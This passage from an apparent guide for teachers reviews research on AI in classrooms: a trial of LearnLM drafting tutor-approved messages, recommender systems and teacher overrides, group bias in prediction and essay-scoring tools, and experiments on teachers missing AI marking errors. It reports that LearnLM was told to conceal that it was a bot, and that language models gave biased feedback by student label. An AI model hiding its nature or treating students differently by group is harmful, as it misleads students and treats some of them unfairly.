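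The trial randomly assigned 165 students aged 13 to 15 to either written hints (91 students) or tutoring by chat (74). Whenever a student in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM received the student's wrong answer and the misunderstanding that usually causes it. It drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft before anything reached the student. Both kinds of session looked the same to students, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, although students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI.

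Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. In some of those they altered only a character or two, usually to delete an emoji, and counting these as unchanged raises the share to 76.4%. Pacing was the reason for 44.3% of the 926 changes, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or fitted it better to the facts of the exercise, and 19.5% adjusted its tone.

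| After a mistake on the first question | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Solved any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

These figures account for students' performance before the trial. Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat written hints on the current unit, though the measured gap may be slightly overstated because students who cancelled a tutoring session were counted as having received a hint. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next unit is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that the advantage is real. They measured it on the same day as the tutoring, so it doesn't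 show what students remembered a month later.

### What the trial says about approval

The tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, mostly to fix problems that a check for factual mistakes would have missed. For example, a draft that asks a student to explain an answer once more can be accurate and still make her close the chat. All five supervising tutors who gave interviews brought up this problem.

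The trial doesn't show how many errors the tutors missed. Afterwards, tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful, which the LearnLM Team reports as 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM told a student that he had chosen "certain" when he had chosen "impossible". But the tutors searched only the drafts that someone had already changed. Any wrong explanation that a tutor had approved as written would be among the 2,691 unchanged messages, so 0.1% is a minimum. If tutors had reread 300 of those at random and found no errors, they could have concluded that no more than about 1% were wrong.

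No student in the trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the learning results reflect the model and the tutor together. The trial can't show how much the tutor's approval contributed.

It is even weaker evidence about Mr Brandt, because the 17 tutors were qualified teachers who sat on call for these chats and had no classroom to run. Afterwards, six of them took part in a simulation in which colleagues playing students started a new chat every minute until the tutor could no longer cope. On average, tutors reached that point at 2.3 simultaneous chats when writing everything themselves and at 3.5 when approving LearnLM's drafts. Each chat took longer with LearnLM (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9), but tutors could handle more at once, so the estimated total rose from 35 to 41 chats an hour.

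If ten of Mr Brandt's 28 students need help at the same moment, approving every message would take about three such tutors, each working at full capacity. A typical supervised session had about eight exchanges, so he would have to read about 80 drafts. At 15 seconds each, that would take 20 minutes of the lesson, while the ten students waited for replies and the other 18 did without him. He would probably do better to let a well-tested chatbot reply on its own during the lesson and read a few complete conversations afterwards, starting with those in which the student suddenly stopped answering.

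## Recommender systems: how the next activity or course is chosen, and when to overrule it

Mr Brandt can find time to check 28 recommendations a week, though not to read 80 chatbot drafts during a lesson. Knowing what to look for is harder, because the recommender could have put "Equations: first steps" at the top of Tilda's list in several different ways, each with its own typical mistake.

### Four ways to choose

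In *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025) sort the traditional methods by the data they need. Content-based filtering compares descriptions of the material with a student's profile. Suppose Tilda's profile lists "equations, short exercises, level 1", with the level taken from Monday's quiz. The easy unit matches all three labels, while her class's unit is at level 2 and matches only two, so the system ranks the easy unit first. This method tends to keep recommending similar material, and a wrong label in the profile distorts every list of recommendations until somebody corrects it.

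Collaborative filtering bases its recommendations on what similar students did, not on the content. If seven of ten students with histories like Tilda's went on to the easy unit, the software recommends it to her too. Those seven may have needed the unit, or they may have opened it because the software recommended it, in which case the software is repeating its own earlier choices.

Knowledge-based filtering follows a map of prerequisites, which experts often draw by hand. For example, one-step equations come before two-step equations, and both come before simultaneous equations. The software finds the earliest skill a student hasn't mastered and starts there. It estimates Tilda's mastery of linear equations at 0.18, so it sends her back to that skill and keeps everything that depends on it closed to her. But Mr Brandt can follow the reasoning and see which estimate to check.

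Selection by trial and error, which researchers call a multi-armed bandit, needs no theory about the student. The software tries different options on different students, scores the results and increasingly picks the option with the best average. Suppose it gives 100 students a worked example and another 100 a practice set. If 62 students in the first group and 55 in the second solve the next equation, the software will favour the worked example, although a gap that small could easily be chance.

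*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) had enough data to avoid this problem. The researchers worked with CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free online courses. When a student gets a science question wrong, CK-12's system shows a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, some definitions or another aid before a second try. For several months the system picked the aid at random, and the researchers analysed only questions with at least 100 results per aid. The trained system beat random choice in a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions. An earlier experiment that they cite had six or seven results per aid, and its trained system was only slightly better than random choice. A single school will rarely have enough students, so the supplier has to do this work.

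Choosing a different aid for each student often worked little better than giving everyone the aid that worked best on average. Personalisation may help more when it sets the difficulty of problems. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues report a randomised trial in ten Taipei high schools, where students took a five-month Python course with the same materials and chatbot. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, and for the other half an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels. Among the 770 students analysed, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile.

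### What counts as a good recommendation

Somebody has to decide what the software should maximise. In this invented example, three equation activities each win on a different measure:

| Activity | Students who open it when offered | Average time spent | Solve a similar equation a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 70% | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Long video | 40% | 35 minutes | 45% |
| Ten mixed problems | 30% | 15 minutes | 65% |

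The software recommends the game if it maximises clicks, the video if it maximises time on task, and the mixed problems only if it uses results from the later test. Those results take a week to arrive, and they are poor evidence of which activity helped most unless the software assigned the activities at random, because the students who choose mixed problems may be stronger to begin with.

*Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems* (2024), a systematic review, warns that engagement and satisfaction don't necessarily go together with learning. Clicks and minutes are still tempting measures because they are available immediately. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022) reports a randomised trial in an app for children learning to read English. Children engaged over 60% more with stories selected for their preferences than with those selected by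 editors. The researchers optimised for engagement because learning was slower to show and hard to measure accurately, so the trial doesn't show whether the children's reading improved. *The Flip Side of ALS*, a chapter in an open textbook for teachers, points out that a video can play to the end with nobody watching, so viewing time is a weak measure even of attention.

Askarbekuly and colleagues measured both engagement and mastery in a two-week experiment with about 5,700 users of an app that teaches beginners Muslim prayer. Learners averaged 6.2 sessions with collaborative filtering, 5.6 with a fixed sequence designed by the app's team, and 5.0 with knowledge-based filtering. Mastery scores were highest with the fixed sequence (0.46), followed by knowledge-based filtering (0.42) and collaborative filtering (0.39). Click rates were about 30% for all three, so clicks alone would not have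 shown these differences.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ranking.

The researchers didn't show that the differences in mastery were statistically significant. Their formula also scores mastery of a skill as zero until the learner takes a quiz on it, so a sequence with earlier quizzes gets a higher score even if nobody learns more.

Test results can also conflict with each other. Schmucker and colleagues found that the aid that most improved a student's second try was not always the best one for later questions. For example, showing the first letter of the answer probably helps with the second try but teaches very little. They chose a score that weighted the second try at 40% and the student's ability over the whole session at 60%. Choosing those weights is a judgement about teaching, and a school can ask its supplier who made the equivalent judgement for the product it uses.

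A recommender in Flanders was designed to predict which activities students would open, which didn't match what teachers wanted. It averaged the predictions over a class and showed the teacher up to 50 suggestions. In *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice* (Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate, 2025), six teachers tried it and rated its recommendations 2.9 out of 5 on average. The suggestions were mostly on the right topic but often at the wrong level. One teacher wanted a single topic at three levels and found even 20 items too many.

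### When a student gets nearly everything right

Suppose Tilda has started the easy unit, where the software aims for 80% correct answers. Under the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the software should give her questions about 1.4 points below her ability. But its estimate of her ability is 1.5 points too low, so the questions are 2.9 points below her true ability, and she gets about 95% of them right.

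One good evening is weak evidence that she has been placed too low. A correctly placed student has a 7% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20, so in a class of 28, about two would do so by luck. Over 40 questions, the chance of getting at least 38 right falls below 1%. A score that high over 40 questions is Mr Brandt's signal to move her up, once he has made sure that she did the work herself.

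An adaptive quiz should eventually correct the mistake on its own. With the chess-style rule described earlier, the software would need roughly two dozen answers to cut the error from 1.5 points to 0.5. Easy questions slow down the correction, so it would need only about a dozen answers if it chose questions for a 50% success rate instead.

A recommender may not correct itself if it recalculates Tilda's level only at the end of the unit, or if the unit contains nothing hard enough. Her correct answers show that the estimate is too low, but give little indication of how far. A student 1.5 points above the estimate gets 95% right and a student 3 points above it gets 99% right, a difference of about one question in 20. By the formula for how much information a question provides, Tilda would have to answer about 80 of these easy questions to measure her ability as precisely as 16 well-matched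 ones would.

The records used for collaborative filtering can have the same gap. If no student with a low estimate ever gets the harder unit, the records contain no such student succeeding in it, and the software has no evidence for recommending it to the next such student.

The remedy is to offer something harder now and then. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of a Placement Assessment for an Adaptive Learning System*, describe a version of this in ALEKS, the maths platform they work for. Its placement test has at most 16 questions. The software picks one of them at random from all the topics and doesn't count it towards the student's result. Across 116,276 tests, students correctly answered 8% of the random questions on topics that the software had classed as unknown to them. Most questions aren't multiple choice, so many of the students who answered correctly probably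 did know the topic.

Mr Brandt can run the same test on paper with five questions from the class's own unit. If they are two points harder than the ones Tilda has been getting, she should solve three or four, while a student whose estimate was right would solve about two.

### From the next exercise to the next school year

A teacher can reasonably accept the next recommended exercise without checking it. But a course level or study route can last for years, and the student's later results may never show what she could have done in a different one.

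| Recommendation | What a mistake costs | What the teacher should know before accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Next exercise | A minute or two | Whether the range of difficulty suits the class, and whether students can ask for harder work |
| Unit for the next two weeks | The topic the class is covering | Which answers led to it, how old they are, and how the student does away from the software |
| Course level | A year at the wrong level | What evidence the tool used, how students it placed at that level got on, and when a student can move |
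| Study route | Access to later courses or qualifications | Which routes the tool left out, what the student wants, and how hard it is to switch |

For a course level, a single test is thin evidence. *Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students* describes an experiment at seven American colleges in which an algorithm that combined several measures predicted students' later performance better than the colleges' existing placement tests. (A tool that recommends course levels to teachers is also high-risk under the European Commission's draft.)

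### How often teachers overrule the software

The most detailed figures come from Cognitive Tutor, an American algebra program that normally moves students on once they have mastered a section. Teachers can move a student to a different section at any time. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) analysed two years of records from 18 high schools. Teachers moved students before mastery in about 1% of sections in the first year and 2% in the second. The software moved students on without mastery in 13% and 15% of sections, because the students had run out of problems.

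The researchers inferred the teachers' reasons from the records. Some teachers moved students who had fallen behind their classmates. Others moved a whole class on the same day, or took nearly everyone out of a section they apparently didn't want to use. Moves were more common in the second half of the school year, perhaps because state exams were approaching. Differences between schools accounted for 30% of the variation in the first year and 43% in the second, while differences between students accounted for 3% and 1%. Many of these overrides seem to have depended more on the timetable or school policy than on a teacher's knowledge of a particular child.

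Teachers who rarely override the software may still not follow its recommendations. When ALEKS recommended a different course, most students stayed where they were. Matayoshi and colleagues counted 19,416 students in classes where the software recommended at least one move but no student moved. Another 1,948 students were in classes that acted on a recommendation and were working in the course the software suggested for them. The researchers think workload is a plausible reason, since a teacher who follows the recommendations has to manage several courses at once.

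Some of the students who stayed in their course were in Tilda's position. Most of those with a recommendation two courses higher had final scores close to the maximum, so they had little left to learn in the course. Students who moved up didn't hit this ceiling. The teachers decided who moved, so this isn't a fair test of the recommendations. The company was also evaluating its own product, which is common in this field. Education Week (2024), citing a study by the research organisation foundry10, reports that ed-tech companies have done most of the research on adaptive tools.

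### Whether overruling helps

In the Cognitive Tutor data, students whose teachers had moved them at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test than classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. Israni and colleagues did not randomize the moves, so teachers may have moved students who were struggling in ways the earlier scores missed. If such a hidden factor mattered as much as the earlier scores did, the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to −0.29 standard deviations.

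The estimated effect also varied by classroom and was negative in most but positive in some. Because the comparison is between classmates, it provides little evidence about classes that moved together. It also doesn't separate students whose mastery estimate was right from those whose estimate was wrong, which is the distinction that matters for Tilda. Moving on early probably hurts a student who hasn't learned the material and helps one who has.

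Dutch teachers work in the opposite order, recommending a secondary track for each pupil near the end of primary school, before the pupil takes a standardised test. If the score points to a higher track, the teacher has to reconsider the recommendation but doesn't have to change it. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2025) compared pupils who had just reached the required score with pupils one point short of it. Teachers raised their recommendation for only 3.5% to 19.5% of those who had just reached it, depending on the track and year.

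Those few changes did some good and some harm. Letting teachers reconsider raised the share of pupils recommended for the higher track by at least 6 percentage points among those who would complete it only if recommended, and by at least 7 points among those who would end up in the lower track anyway. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show how well teachers chose whom to move up. Ichino and colleagues conclude that teachers should still be allowed to raise recommendations, unless one cares far more about sparing pupils a switch between tracks than about pupils who never get a chance at the higher one.

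Teachers have information about students that software lacks. Niu Gao and Sara Adan of PPIC, a Californian research institute, found that teachers typically consider maturity, persistence and motivation, which help predict success, when recommending maths courses. They also found cases in which the recommendations were biased against high-achieving minority students. A teacher's judgement that a student isn't ready can reflect months of observation or simply low expectations, and the teacher may not be able to tell which.

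Asking teachers to decide before they see the software's suggestion may not be enough. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, 59 trainee teachers predicted students' final grades from eight facts, such as earlier grades and absences. Accuracy did not differ significantly between trainees who saw the AI's prediction first and those who made their own first. But the trainees had never met these students, so they could not add knowledge of their own, as Mr Brandt could after watching Tilda solve equations at the board.

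It seems sensible, then, to ask teachers for a reason when they overrule a consequential recommendation, and to prefer a fact the software lacked, such as the phone keypad, over a general impression. If a teacher has only an impression, a short paper test can check it.

When the evidence is unclear, it is usually safer to err by moving a student up, because work that is too hard produces wrong answers within days, while a student whose work is too easy can get excellent marks all year. This holds only if she can actually move back down, but in the Cognitive Tutor schools, only 2% of teachers' moves in the first year and 8% in the second took a student back to an earlier unit.

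## Bias between groups of students: what a teacher can and cannot detect

The phone keypad that lowered Tilda's estimate could have affected anyone in her class, but some errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose that Emir, the boy who could solve equations but not the word problem about concert tickets, started learning the school's language two years ago. If the software underrates him because of his reading, it probably underrates many other second-language learners, most of them in schools Mr Brandt will never see.

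Software is biased if it rates students from different groups differently when they are alike in what it is supposed to measure. A gap between groups doesn't by itself show bias. If second-language learners have missed more maths lessons, for example, an accurate quiz will give them lower estimates of maths skill on average.

### How bias gets in

One source of bias is unrepresentative data. Suppose a supplier estimated the slip rate, which is how often students who have a skill still answer incorrectly, almost entirely from native speakers' answers and got 0.1, but Emir's real slip rate on word problems is 0.3. He gets a word problem wrong when the software's estimate that he has the skill is 0.88. The software lowers the estimate to 0.55. With his real slip rate and the other example numbers unchanged, it would fall to 0.77.

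Removing ethnicity or first language from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other information can stand in for them. A postcode is often a good indicator of family income. If few students from one part of town took advanced maths in the past, a recommender may suggest it less often to the next student from there, whatever her marks. Writing style can also act as a proxy. According to *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), research on essay scoring has found that language models pick up demographic cues from style even when the writer's group isn't labelled.

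A language model's feedback can also depend on what a teacher tells it about a student. If the request includes the student's name or says that she is a language learner, the feedback may have a different tone or reflect lower expectations of her.

### Three measures

Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for students in one group than for equally able students in another. Suppose Emir, a second-language learner, has an ability one point above an equation's difficulty, so the Rasch model gives him a 73% chance of solving it. If the concert-ticket word problem based on that equation is one point harder for second-language learners, his actual chance is 50%. To find such questions, an analyst groups students by their score on the rest of the test and compares success rates within each score group. This method fails if the whole test consists of word problems, because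 the scores used for matching then also underestimate second-language learners' ability.

Among the students in each group who were doing fine, the false alarm rate is the share who got a warning. Calibration by group measures whether a score means the same for every group. If 60% of flagged native speakers go on to fail, about 60% of flagged second-language learners should too.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as in this invented example:

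| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, and later failed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Not flagged, but later failed | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| False alarms among those who passed | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |

Flagged students are equally likely to fail in both groups, but students in group B who are doing fine are three times as likely to be flagged. When the groups' actual failure rates differ, a system generally cannot equalise every measure in this table unless it predicts perfectly. A supplier that calls its product fair should therefore say by which measure.

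### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that scored students in the middle grades on their chance of finishing high school on time. It used attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results and demographic data, and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. School counsellors used the results to decide whom to look at first.

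The Markup reported in 2023 that an internal state analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students. This suggests that the system flagged students in both groups too readily.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found what seems to be the opposite pattern among students whose actual rate of on-time graduation was 80%. White students in this group had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. Both scores fall in the high-risk category, but a counsellor who works up from the lowest score reaches the white students first, although both groups need help equally.

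The two findings are consistent if the state counted false alarms as a share of students who went on to graduate, as in the table above. In 2019–20, 94% of white students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. A system that flags a larger share of a group with a lower graduation rate will usually also flag a larger share of the students in that group who go on to graduate, even if it understates the group's risk at any given score.

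The scores were also easy to misread. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students, 60% of whom had graduated on time. But by Perdomo and colleagues' figures, about 80% of non-white students with that score graduated. Even in the high-risk category, just under 70% of students graduated.

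Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly alike, so a difference in graduation would probably come from the label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 2 points lower to 11.6 points higher, so the label may have had no effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far from the line.

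A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have chosen students for help just as well using information about their schools and districts, without individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state.

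The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts that it wanted to explore tools suited to schools' current needs and that they should rely on local data in the meantime.

### Six students out of 28

Wisconsin had results from about 215,000 students to study, while Mr Brandt has 28 students, six of whom are second-language learners. A wrong recommendation for one of those six raises their group's error rate by 17 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for the other 22 students.

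Suppose a teacher finds that the recommender has wrongly sent four students to easier work: two of the six second-language learners (33%) and two of the other 22 students (9%). Even a gap this large could be due to chance. If the software had picked four students from the class at random, at least two would have been second-language learners 19% of the time.

Real bias can just as easily go unnoticed. If the software misplaces 20% of second-language learners and 10% of everyone else, about a quarter of classes like his will have no misplaced second-language learners. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, somebody would need results from roughly 20 to 25 such classes. A large school might get that many from one or two year groups, and a supplier with thousands of students should try to do this check.

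So Mr Brandt can find out that the software is wrong about Emir, and perhaps why, but he can't tell from his own class whether it is wrong about second-language learners in general.

### What recent tests found

The largest recent test of knowledge estimates used 15.9 million maths answers from Eedi, the platform in the British tutoring trial. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often four neural-network models predicted a higher chance of success for a right answer than for a wrong one. The models did so 76% to 81% of the time overall, but the rate was 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points lower for students eligible for free school meals or similar support than for other students.

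Less accurate estimates can be too high as well as too low, and the researchers don't claim that the gap harmed anyone. The most accurate model had the widest gap, but only by half a point, and it beat the others by about four points overall. Poorer students probably got better predictions from it too, so going back to an older model is unlikely to help them.

On the researchers' main measure, the gap for the worst of 195 maths skills was more than five times the overall gap, and up to 39 skills had gaps too large to be explained by chance. Two standard methods of reducing bias during model training made almost no difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that people review mastery decisions for the skills and groups where an audit finds a problem. That seems realistic to ask of teachers, since a supplier could give Mr Brandt a list of five skills on which to double-check Emir's estimate.

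A school can't assume that these results apply to its own product. In data from the Open University, the same models showed a gap by gender but none by neighbourhood deprivation, and both findings changed when the researchers changed the mark at which an answer counted as correct.

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), a language model scored 12,100 English essays by speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within the same band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of East Asian languages. It also moved 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages to a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

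This may reflect a real difference in writing quality rather than bias. The high band runs from 4.0 to 5.0, so the model's scores would be correct if most of the German writers in it deserved a 5 and most of the Japanese writers a 4. The public data contain only the bands, not the exact scores, and Gayed leaves the question open.

Models may also disadvantage language learners even when they apply the same standard to everyone. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models often mark grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters. Students with strong ideas but weak grammar would presumably lose the most. The paper recommends estimating the harshness from a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for it, but applying the same correction to every student would leave differences between groups in place.

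The evidence on written feedback is clearer, because researchers can change the description of a student and keep the essay the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) did this by having four language models comment on 600 essays by American eighth graders. When the prompt described the writer as an English language learner, the comments focused more on spelling and grammar and less on evidence and argument. Students described as Black got more praise and less substantive criticism, and those described as having a learning disability got comments in simpler language and advice to write shorter sentences.

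Some of this could be sensible teaching, since a language learner may want more help with grammar. But the essays contained the same mistakes however the student was described, and attention to grammar displaced comments on the argument. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. A teacher can therefore avoid much of the problem by leaving the label out of the prompt and asking for specific help the student needs, such as with verb tenses.

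The effect also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) told six models that an essay came from John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed one. Feedback from three of the models varied with the stated author, slightly for GPT-5 mini and strongly for the small Llama 3. The other three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no detectable difference. Newer models have come out since the study, so a school should test the tool it uses.

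### Checks a teacher can make

The most direct check is to submit the same work again with a different name or description. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), changing "White" to "Black" in a prompt lowered ChatGPT's score for an identical third-grade essay. A teacher can conclude little from a single pair like this, because a chatbot may score the same essay differently on two attempts. Du and colleagues therefore also resubmitted unchanged essays to see how much the feedback normally varied.

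A teacher can do the same on a small scale by removing personal details from an essay and submitting it five times under each of two invented names, starting a new conversation each time. If the name made no difference, all five scores for one of the two names would be higher than all five for the other in only one test in 126. With three submissions per name, this would happen in one test in ten. For written comments, a colleague who doesn't know which name each comment was written for can count how many deal with grammar and how many with ideas.

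Ten submissions may still be too few to reveal a subtle difference. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, gave the behaviour-plan tools of MagicSchool and Google Gemini the same description of a struggling, aggressive student. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the non-profit used white-coded names 50 times and Black-coded names 50 times. According to Education Week (2025), "Annie" tended to get strategies for calming the situation, while "Lakeesha" tended to get "immediate" responses. A teacher who read only Lakeesha's plan would have had nothing to compare it with. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against using AI for behaviour plans.

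Swapping names is less useful for an adaptive quiz, which may never use the name. If the supplier provides test accounts, a school can enter identical answers under two profiles that differ only in postcode or first language. This test won't reveal a problem like Emir's, where the bias comes from the questions.

Mr Brandt can compare how the software treats students with similar work. Suppose Emir and a classmate each solve four of five equations on paper, but the software has sent only Emir to the easier unit. Mr Brandt opens both sets of quiz answers and finds that Emir's mistakes are all in word problems. He can correct Emir's placement and report his suspicion that the word problems led to it.

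Teachers can make such suspicions useful to others by recording them on a shared form. The form should include the tool, the date, what the student did, what the software produced, what the teacher expected and the evidence for that expectation. Someone authorised to see the school's records can add the student's group later. Suppose a school collects 24 reports in a year and ten concern second-language learners, who make up six in every 28 students. The school would expect about five reports for this group, and ten or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But teachers may be watching these students more closely, so the school should next ask the supplier for error rates by group and by skill. It should also ask how many students those rates cover, since 71% of the students in Dang and colleagues' Eedi data had no record of whether they were disadvantaged.

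### Whether a teacher's review makes the result fairer

Research reviewed by Tan and colleagues found that teachers, especially white teachers, overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism, and that they expect less of language learners and students with learning disabilities. The language models in Tan and colleagues' experiment showed similar biases. A teacher who shares a model's assumptions is unlikely to notice anything wrong with its feedback, so teacher review may be least effective at catching the most familiar stereotypes.

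Review also can't correct much if teachers barely edit what the software produces. Du and colleagues cite research showing that teachers tend to pass AI feedback on to students with minimal changes. (How often reviewers catch errors of any kind is a question for the experiments on automation bias.)

A registered trial was designed to measure the combined effect on marking. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to have 3,000 teachers each mark one handwritten piece of student work, with the student's name assigned at random. A third would mark without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant trained to give either fair or harsh guidance. Comparing the gap in marks between names with and without AI would show whether the tool reduces teachers' bias or adds to it. The trial was due to end on 10 July 2026, but the registry entry,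 last updated in January, contains no results.

Even this trial could miss a modest effect. With two names and 1,000 teachers per condition, it can reliably detect only a change in the gap of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. The teachers also don't know the student, so the trial can't show what happens when they do.

Until there is better evidence, schools can hide names when teachers mark or check written work. They can't do this for course placement, because teachers are consulted there for what they know about the student. But they can check teachers' overrides for bias as they would check the software. Suppose that, among students with the same borderline paper score, teachers moved 12 of 60 native speakers up a level but only 1 of 20 second-language learners. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it isn't strong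 enough evidence to accuse anyone of bias, but a second teacher could review the 19 second-language learners who weren't moved up, with their names removed.

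## Do teachers catch AI errors? Results of experiments

Researchers test how well teachers check AI output by planting errors in it and measuring how many the teachers miss. Ordinary records can't show this, because nobody knows which of the outputs teachers accepted were wrong.

A teacher who rejected all of an AI's advice would catch every error, so it also matters how much correct advice reviewers reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". A good reviewer accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

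### A wrong mark and 1,339 teachers

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a study in Greece, is the most direct test on working teachers. It showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating whether each of the five parts of the answer was right or wrong. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four parts right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw one with only one part right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

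The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark of 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

| The mark of 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% range) |
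|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 further away (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | 0.11 closer (0.63 closer to 0.41 further away) |

The study's headline result is that the distance was 22% larger when a harsh mark had an AI label. This is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%, and the rest comes from adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and background. The true increase could be from about 8% to 36%.

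For lenient marks, the AI label made no detectable difference. But the estimate is so uncertain that the label could have done as much harm as it did with harsh marks, or helped by twice that amount. This result therefore doesn't show that teachers are safe from lenient AI errors.

### How much of the error teachers removed

The label matters less than how much of the error remained under either label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. On average, teachers removed 54% of a harsh error when they attributed it to a colleague and 47% when they attributed it to AI, but only 36% to 40% of a lenient error. Teachers therefore ended up further from the fair mark when the 5 was too generous, whether it was labelled as a colleague's or AI's, although press coverage has concentrated on harsh AI marks.

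The main article reports average distances, not how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. An average of 1.58 could mean that about half the teachers kept the 5 and the others gave an 8, in which case half of the students would get the mark they deserved. It could also mean that most teachers gave a 6 or a 7, in which case hardly any students would get the mark they deserved, even though nearly every teacher had made a correction.

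The experiment also had no group that marked the work without seeing a 5 first, so it can't show how strongly the 5 influenced teachers. Some may have disagreed that each part of the answer was worth two points. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the labels, which held up when the researchers moved the fair mark by a point in either direction.

### Why harsh AI marks survived

After entering their marks, teachers rated the AI or colleague that had given the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. When the mark was lenient, teachers rated the AI lower than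 the colleague on all five measures and corrected its mark more firmly.

This explanation is plausible but not well established. The ratings came after the mark, so teachers may have been justifying what they had just done. The article also contradicts itself on the main point, reporting both that teachers rated the human grader as more able, even when the mark was harsh, and that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability. The explanation requires the second finding to be true.

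Almost half of the teachers (48%) used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, but on average they were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in an interview that this distrust had not made teachers more vigilant (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no detectable effect among the others. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* calls this one of the study's most striking findings. But an effect detectable in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, and the researchers advise caution. This evidence doesn't justify a school choosing its reviewers by age.

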